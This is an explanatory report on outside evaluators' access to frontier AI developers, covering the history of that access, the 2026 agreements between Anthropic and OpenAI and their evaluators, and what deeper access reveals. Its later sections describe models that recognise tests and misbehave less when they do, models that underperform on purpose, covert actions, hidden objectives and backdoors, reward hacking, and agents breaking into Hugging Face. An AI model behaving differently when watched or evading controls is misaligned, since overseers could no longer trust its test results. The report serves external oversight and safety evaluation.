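# External access to closed AI developers: what outsiders see, what becomes public and what changes

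## What is external access to an AI developer, and why do outsiders ask for it?

External access to an AI developer is permission or legal power for people outside the company to use its systems, read its records or question its staff. It matters most at the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, so outsiders depend largely on what the companies choose to publish.

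A closed developer is a company that keeps its AI models, training records and internal safety evidence from the public. In a narrower sense, a single model is closed if its developer does not release its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can copy, run and alter the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits its proposal for outside inspection to closed-weight models, partly because outsiders do not always face the same obstacles with a model they can download.

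A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep its records and staff closed to outsiders. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, people who downloaded them did not get the internal work behind OpenAI's safety experiments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods of those experiments and gave OpenAI recommendations. Most disputes about external access concern developers' records and staff.

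### Systems, information and staff

Access to systems means using the models themselves. The shallowest form, black-box access, lets an outsider only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets an outsider inspect or alter the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). One example of access to a system is METR's pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, summarised publicly in June 2026.

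A case from 2025 illustrates access to both information and staff. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report on the possibility that its models might sabotage work inside the company. A risk report is a developer's own assessment of the dangers its models pose and of its safeguards. Anthropic gave METR access to information by sharing existing internal documents unredacted and answering questions in writing. It also let METR interview key employees, a form of access to staff.

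A team that can only send prompts may learn that a model can write malicious code, but it will not learn whether anyone at the company monitors the model when it works on the company's own software. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from models, computing hardware and governance together, so an outsider who examines only the model can misjudge the danger even if their findings about the model are correct.

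### The information gap

Until recently, most outside testing took place shortly before a model went on sale. That timing suits dangers that reach the public through customers, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why danger often arises in other ways. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that no customer has ever used, and employees can misuse it. The model itself, working with some autonomy inside the company, can pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps even during training. Testing just before launch comes too late for these risks because they can all arise during internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before or without public release.

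Outsiders cannot reliably measure the gap between what companies use and what outsiders know about, and this is a large part of their complaint. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and iteration before releasing GPT-4. Of the 20 researchers interviewed for that paper who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One predicted that companies would hold back their strongest base models and sell cheaper models trained from them. These are the expectations of a small group, and they tell us little about how often companies hold models back. But in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe developers as already using highly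 capable models internally to automate research, with limited outside oversight. They want companies to disclose what such models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge.

Outsiders also don't know how carefully companies check these models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggested that internal models may run with fewer safety constraints and get less systematic testing than released ones, but acknowledged that this was speculative because outsiders lack insight into them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight would compel companies to provide it.

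Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary black-box access lets a skilled outsider infer a model's design features, extract some of its training data or train an imitation on its answers. Deeper access exposes more. Some safety evidence is also dangerous in itself. Developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons, because those details could help someone do it. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential, so they argue that qualified outsiders should read them in private and publish conclusions. Several of these researchers work for organisations that do this kind of checking and would gain from more demand for it.

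The same fact can be both a trade secret and safety evidence. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026), that this overlap leads to arguments and to redactions, the removal of information from an evaluator's report at the developer's demand before publication. Readers usually cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph described a training method or something that would embarrass the developer.

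### Who asks for access

An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. METR is the best-known nonprofit of this kind. According to a March 2024 TIME profile, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop such tests. METR first tested whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and spread copies of itself, and later whether models could carry out complex tasks without supervision. Evaluators want more access than customers get. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that if testers cannot get dangerous behaviour out of a model even with its safety filters removed and the right to fine-tune it (to train it further on their own examples), that is much better evidence that ordinary users will fail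 too.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. National security is one of their main concerns. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before the models were released.

Academics more often want general knowledge about how models work inside or how to test them. Those without access use other models instead. Goyal and colleagues, for example, studied how much access an auditor needs by training about 3,000 small models and probing four language models with public weights. AI Lab Watch suggested a compromise for researchers who study models' internals. The researchers would send their code to a company, which would run it on a private model and return only the results.

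Journalists want access so that they can describe the company to the public. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* recounted a meeting at Anthropic's offices in which a researcher, Evan Hubinger, proposed building a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, and a co-founder, Jared Kaplan, warned him not to assume his hypothesis was true. The account gives a vivid view of how staff reason, at a meeting the company let a reporter attend. Other reporting depends on employees who speak without permission. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from December 2025, argued that whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards at all.

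### Testing, reviewing, auditing, investigating

People often call all outside work on AI safety "auditing", and the loose word suggests more assurance than most of the work provides.

Testing is meant to find out what a model can do or tends to do, and the effort involved varies greatly. In red-teaming, a specialist such as a biologist uses any approach they choose to try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. A model evaluation uses a standard set of tasks. AI Lab Watch roughly estimates that a specialist might spend ten hours red-teaming, while a team may have spent 10,000 hours building the tasks for an evaluation.

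In a review, an outsider checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions of a document the company wrote. In November 2026, for example, METR published a review of the automated research part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewer can ask for more evidence, but the company has already framed the question by writing the document.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They concluded that, as of December 2025, auditing of AI developers did not yet exist in their full sense of the term, and that standards for it were only beginning to form. Yet they also counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance,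 which suggests that the boundary between a thorough review and a modest audit is not sharp.

An investigation begins after something has gone wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's July 2026 proposals for what investigators should establish: which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the models' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive anyone, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. Investigators would have to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, which METR thought could take weeks or months. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigation of that summer's attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, took three researchers six days.

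### From informal pilots to a pledge, 2023 to 2026

In the first half of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR, then called ARC Evals, test GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release. Those early arrangements are no longer current. METR received several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and OpenAI did not let it fine-tune the model. OpenAI conceded in its own account of the release that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and fine-tuning. METR later asked people to stop calling this work an audit. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected its results to affect the decision to release.

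Companies made external access sound more established than it was. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had submitted its models to independent evaluators (Amodei, 2023). The statement was accurate but incomplete, and a senator could easily have pictured something much more formal than an informal pilot.

The access then mostly stopped, according to the public record. AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies in 2024 and found only one recent case of an outside evaluator testing a model before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups that apparently included the UK institute. The testers got versions with the safety training still in place and could not fine-tune them. AI Lab Watch listed "currently nothing" for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that independent audits before release were important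 and that it would say more later that year, but AI Lab Watch found no real elaboration. The blog relied on public statements, so it would have missed any secret arrangement. The companies did have some excuse. Anthropic said that working with METR had required a good deal of engineering support, and the tests were immature. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME that March that "the evals are not ready."

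Brundage and colleagues found that by December 2025 a few evaluators had early or privileged access and government institutes had begun to see some internal documents, but most outsiders still had only the same access as ordinary users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint study of misbehaving AI agents. In June, Dario Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

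The larger step came in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it, he committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Some embedded evaluators stay for only weeks or months, but Amodei promised a team of them ongoing access. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He wrote that they could check such things "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express'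 *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also said, according to Reuters, that they should have the right to publish key findings without editorial control.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two of the companies that had given outsiders access to a model in 2023 were now offering to let outsiders examine the company itself. By late November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with embedded evaluators had begun. OpenAI had also signed agreements by then, but the commentator thezvi judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

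### Conduct and disclosure

Access might change what a developer does, including how it trains and guards its models and whether it releases them. It might also change what the public learns. People who argue for access tend to want both and to discuss them together, but either can happen without the other. An evaluator under a nondisclosure agreement can find a flaw and the company can fix it without the public hearing about either. A company can also publish an unfavourable review in full without changing what it does. The fixes that followed the government institutes' tests are evidence that access changes what developers do, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the companies might have found some of the same problems themselves.

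*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that companies often improve released products once their faults become visible, and that internal use removes this pressure. If that is right, publication is one way access changes what a company does, and an evaluator who is not allowed to publish has to persuade the company in private.

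## Who is let in today, and on what terms?

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced seven arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's are with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's are with METR and with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, three groups that study how AI models behave and why. As far as the companies have said, only METR's team at Anthropic had started work with what Anthropic calls employee-like access. The terms of the other six arrangements were narrower or still unsettled.

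Earlier in the year, evaluators could see a good deal but needed a company's permission to talk about it. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. In the joint study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each company received a private report and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reuters has seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are often found in technology firms' contracts, but in a safety evaluation they let the company under review decide how much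 of the evaluator's evidence the public sees.

### The October negotiations

After Amodei promised in September to allow publication without editorial control, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for evaluations included time for the company to fix problems before an evaluator published them.

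Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

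Both companies disputed this account, but neither denied all of it. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators who had worked with it before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information, as it normally did. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI's answer leaves much of the dispute open because it could still redact the most important paragraph of a report.

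According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters had not yet published its story, but Anthropic may already have known that one was coming. The account relies on unnamed sources, so we can't tell from it what changed the company's mind.

The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. Few organisations can do this work, and the same ones serve several developers. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it model access and free usage. A researcher who has seen one company's training methods will still know them when visiting the next. Both companies may also soon sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend partly on those methods.

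In September, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, the letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR published a statement on how it thought risk assessment should work. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

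METR's proposal allows redactions but asks that readers be told about them. So the two sides agree that companies may protect trade secrets, but disagree about who decides when safety evidence is also a trade secret. The company has the stronger position because it can decline to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that control over access gives companies leverage over what evaluators report. There is some direct evidence for this. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack together, said that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

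### Anthropic's three tiers

The terms Anthropic published on 15 October were much closer to Amodei's promise than those Reuters had described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the familiar reasons for showing evaluators more than it shows the public: some safety information is dangerous and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company.

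Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they can challenge publicly.
- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

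METR has the third level of access. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model's network). Excluding architecture fits the worry about rivals, and an evaluator can study a model's behaviour and the company's safeguards without knowing it. The exclusion of privileged information could matter more, because companies often ask lawyers to run internal investigations after something goes wrong, and the resulting documents may be privileged. If Anthropic did this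 after a serious incident, METR could be unable to see some of the records it most needed. There is no evidence that Anthropic has used the exclusion in this way.

SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Requiring approval to publish is easier to defend here than elsewhere, since a careless sentence about biological weapons could itself do harm. But the rule applies to the whole first level, including subjects where publication carries no such danger.

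### Accenture and the question of payment

Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess whether models behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. In September Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but the two companies had not settled what Faculty would see or how it would report. In October Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

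The arrangement has an obvious commercial conflict. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a reason to want leading models to look safe. Anthropic presents this work as useful experience, because Accenture knows how its clients use the technology. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one customer's fees, so the conflict is less severe than it would be for a small firm relying on a single contract. But the two companies are also building a business together, and an unfavourable report could damage it.

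Nonprofits avoid part of this problem. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments. Transluce is taking no payment for its work at OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's goodwill, because it can't continue its evaluations unless the company renews its access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four pilots. Each evaluator examines a different subject, and the terms vary considerably.

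Apollo Research has the most detailed brief. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people are to work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to subvert the controls placed on them or on their successors. They will test four claims, which thezvi quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong testing does not bring it out.
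- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, including checkpoints (versions saved during training). It will also provide training data, test results and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged.

Apollo can look only at the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo kept the right to explain what it could not assess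 and how redactions affected its conclusions. Readers may therefore learn that evidence is missing but be unable to judge the finding that depended on it.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and choose what to investigate within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

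Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, three days before OpenAI's announcement. It describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce's staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

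Transluce has editorial control over its report, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is severe, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce will report what further access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes and may act on the findings, but the public won't be able to tell whether its decision matched the evidence.

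Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, a field called interpretability. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak example of outside scrutiny because its main role is to help OpenAI.

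The table compares the seven arrangements, using the companies' and evaluators' descriptions and press reports. A dash marks an unconfirmed term, not a refusal.

| Arrangement | Systems | Records | Staff contact | Duration | Exclusions | Company approval to publish | Redaction | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can use | Deep access to internal information | Shares Anthropic's offices | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Not needed | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge it publicly | METR takes no payment |
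| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | — | — | Matters outside a narrow scope | Needed | — | — |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | — | — | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | — | Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Four months | Matters outside agreed models, periods and questions | Not needed for conclusions | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | — |
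| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals and training runs | — | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — | — | — | — | — |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints from one large training run | Model attempts and monitoring records | — | — | Other training runs, in the first phase | — | — | METR takes no payment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one internal-only | Selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Six weeks | Publication of results on internal-only models | Not needed, within the limits on content | Intellectual property and other non-public information | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

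### Do OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge?

Altman promised employee-like access, but the November agreements do not provide it. Transluce, an evaluator that signed one, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a limited brief and called it a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation.

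The difference is clearest in contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. This fits the terms thezvi quotes, which mention researchers who can provide context for Apollo and Transluce but not for the other two. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Von Arx, none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. A new employee could normally message a colleague without asking the company's permission.

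As thezvi observes, none of the four pilots directly checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, a check that was central to Amodei's proposal. The closest is a follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet agreed standards for embedded evaluation and that this is a first phase. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not already on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access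 to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That describes the agreements accurately, but it promises less than Altman did. The announcement tied the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that does not specify how reviews should work, and according to thezvi it did not mention Altman's pledge.

Some critics have interests of their own. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, said he had watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. He has reason to be angry with the company, but his account matches the terms the evaluators published.

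The pilots have some value because OpenAI is letting credible outsiders see material that earlier evaluators rarely saw, and some of them can tell the public what they were refused. But Anthropic gives METR access much closer to an employee's while still protecting its model architecture and customer data, which weakens the argument that confidentiality forced OpenAI to choose such narrow terms. OpenAI may have needed more time to prepare, in which case its 2027 agreements should offer broader access.

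### Other developers and the government institutes

Reuters' October reports on embedded evaluators covered only Anthropic and OpenAI. The strongest public evidence of outside access at Google and Meta comes from METR's joint study earlier in the year. METR received the companies' models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It designed the exercise to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This access is substantial, but it doesn't show that either company has let evaluators work inside it for months.

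xAI has given METR model access and free usage. That alone reveals little about whether outsiders can read its records or question its staff. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade in July, along with the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The same index put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. These grades cover much more than access, so a low one is not evidence that a company keeps evaluators out. DeepSeek has published the weights of many of its models, which opens those models to testing but not the company's records.

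The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation get access through voluntary agreements. In 2024, OpenAI said it would give the US body, then called the AI Safety Institute, early access to its next major model. Altman described the aim as improving evaluation methods, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Early access does not by itself entitle officials to question employees, inspect training records or publish what they find. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can also decline to give access to its next model.

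## How much more can outsiders find out when they are given deeper access?

An evaluator who can only prompt a model can sometimes prove that it can do something dangerous, but can hardly ever prove that it can't. If the model fails a test, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. Deeper access helps evaluators distinguish between these explanations. It can also let them find out things that prompting can't reveal, such as whether the company's own staff have already seen the model misbehave.

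In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on prompts alone. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise that paper's objections in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*: evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, their assumptions bias which ones they choose, and they may misread why a model gave a particular answer if they don't know its design. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to give some evaluators deeper access, the debate is mostly about what kind of access each question requires.

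### From prompts to model internals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. At AL1, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information about the model. At AL2, they have substantial information and grey-box access, which means they can see some of the model's internals and fine-tune it. At AL3, they have white-box access and comprehensive information. The paper classifies methods, drawing on published evaluations, earlier research and discussions with experts, but doesn't measure how many more dangers evaluators find at each level.

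With black-box queries, evaluators can find out whether a model produces dangerous output in response to the prompts they try. If the model writes a working exploit, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, but a failure to write one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and the result depends on their skill. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour. Without exposing the model's internals, a developer can help evaluators learn more by turning off the safety filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version that it hasn't trained to refuse. Evaluators can then tell how much of the model's good behaviour depends on safeguards.

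Seeing a model's chain of thought helps evaluators explain why it failed a task. If the model tried to solve the problem and got it wrong, it probably lacks the ability. If the chain of thought shows it deciding to refuse or underperform, the low score understates its ability. But the chain of thought may omit something that affected the answer.

Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test what a model could do if somebody trained away its refusals, as a thief with the weights might. Evaluators with this level of access may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. They can use these to estimate the chance of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. A more skilled team might still get better performance from the same model. A model that the evaluator has altered is also poor evidence of how the original tends to behave.

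White-box access lets an evaluator look for things the model doesn't put into words, by reading its activations or changing them to see what happens. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found it, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. This result is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. Another comparison they cite, by Avi Parrack and colleagues, found only a weak advantage for white-box methods of detecting deception. Evaluators still have to interpret the activations, and even a correct interpretation covers only one model.

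### Training records, logs and documents

An evaluator needs the company's records to learn what it has done. Training records can show whether developers rewarded a behaviour, perhaps by accident. Test logs can show whether the company ran ten tests and published only the best result. Records of how it used its computing hardware can reveal a large undisclosed training run.

Without such records, an evaluator has to rely on the company's word. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was useful, but METR could not check it. Anthropic shared internal documents for METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that the review relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions.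 METR did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind those responses.

Documents are limited as evidence because they describe what ought to happen. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers used known vulnerabilities that it had not fixed. Logs are better evidence of what happened, but they contain only what the company chose to record, and evaluators can search only the systems they know about.

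Records don't replace access to the model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, but according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved. This meant they could not rerun it to test theories about why it behaved as it did.

### A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs

Suppose a model hides its mistakes from the user in 1 run in 1,000. Call this rate p. Each run has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once in N independent runs is:

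1 − (1 − p)^N

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. An evaluator who sees nothing in 3,000 runs can say that the fault probably occurs less than once in 1,000 runs, but not that it never occurs. If it occurs once in 100,000 runs, the evaluator has only a 3% chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs and would need about 300,000 to reach 95%. That may be impractical when each run is a long task. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

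Searching the company's own logs can give an evaluator a much better chance of finding a rare fault. If staff have already run the model a million times in their work, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 runs should appear in the logs about ten times. Even if the search catches only one example in ten, the evaluator has a 63% chance of finding at least one, compared with 3% from running 3,000 new tests. The evaluator also learns that the fault occurred in real work and can check whether anyone at the company noticed. A new model has few logs to search, so this works best for models that the company already uses internally.

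The formula holds only if the runs are independent and the fault is as common in tests as in ordinary use. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times is much less informative than it looks, because that scenario may never provoke the fault. It is a more serious problem if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. The fault then appears in 1 test in 10,000, and 3,000 runs have a 26% chance of revealing it instead of 95%. If the model recognises every test, the chance is zero however many the evaluator runs. An evaluator who sees only clean results can't tell which of these situations produced them.

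### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that white-box access is necessary because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The written reasoning of recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta has included speculation that they might be in a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo examined whether this affected behaviour by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this kind of editing.

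Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but methods that read its internal activity found unspoken signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations and models with reduced safeguards. It thinks outsiders should be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the company's own testers can.

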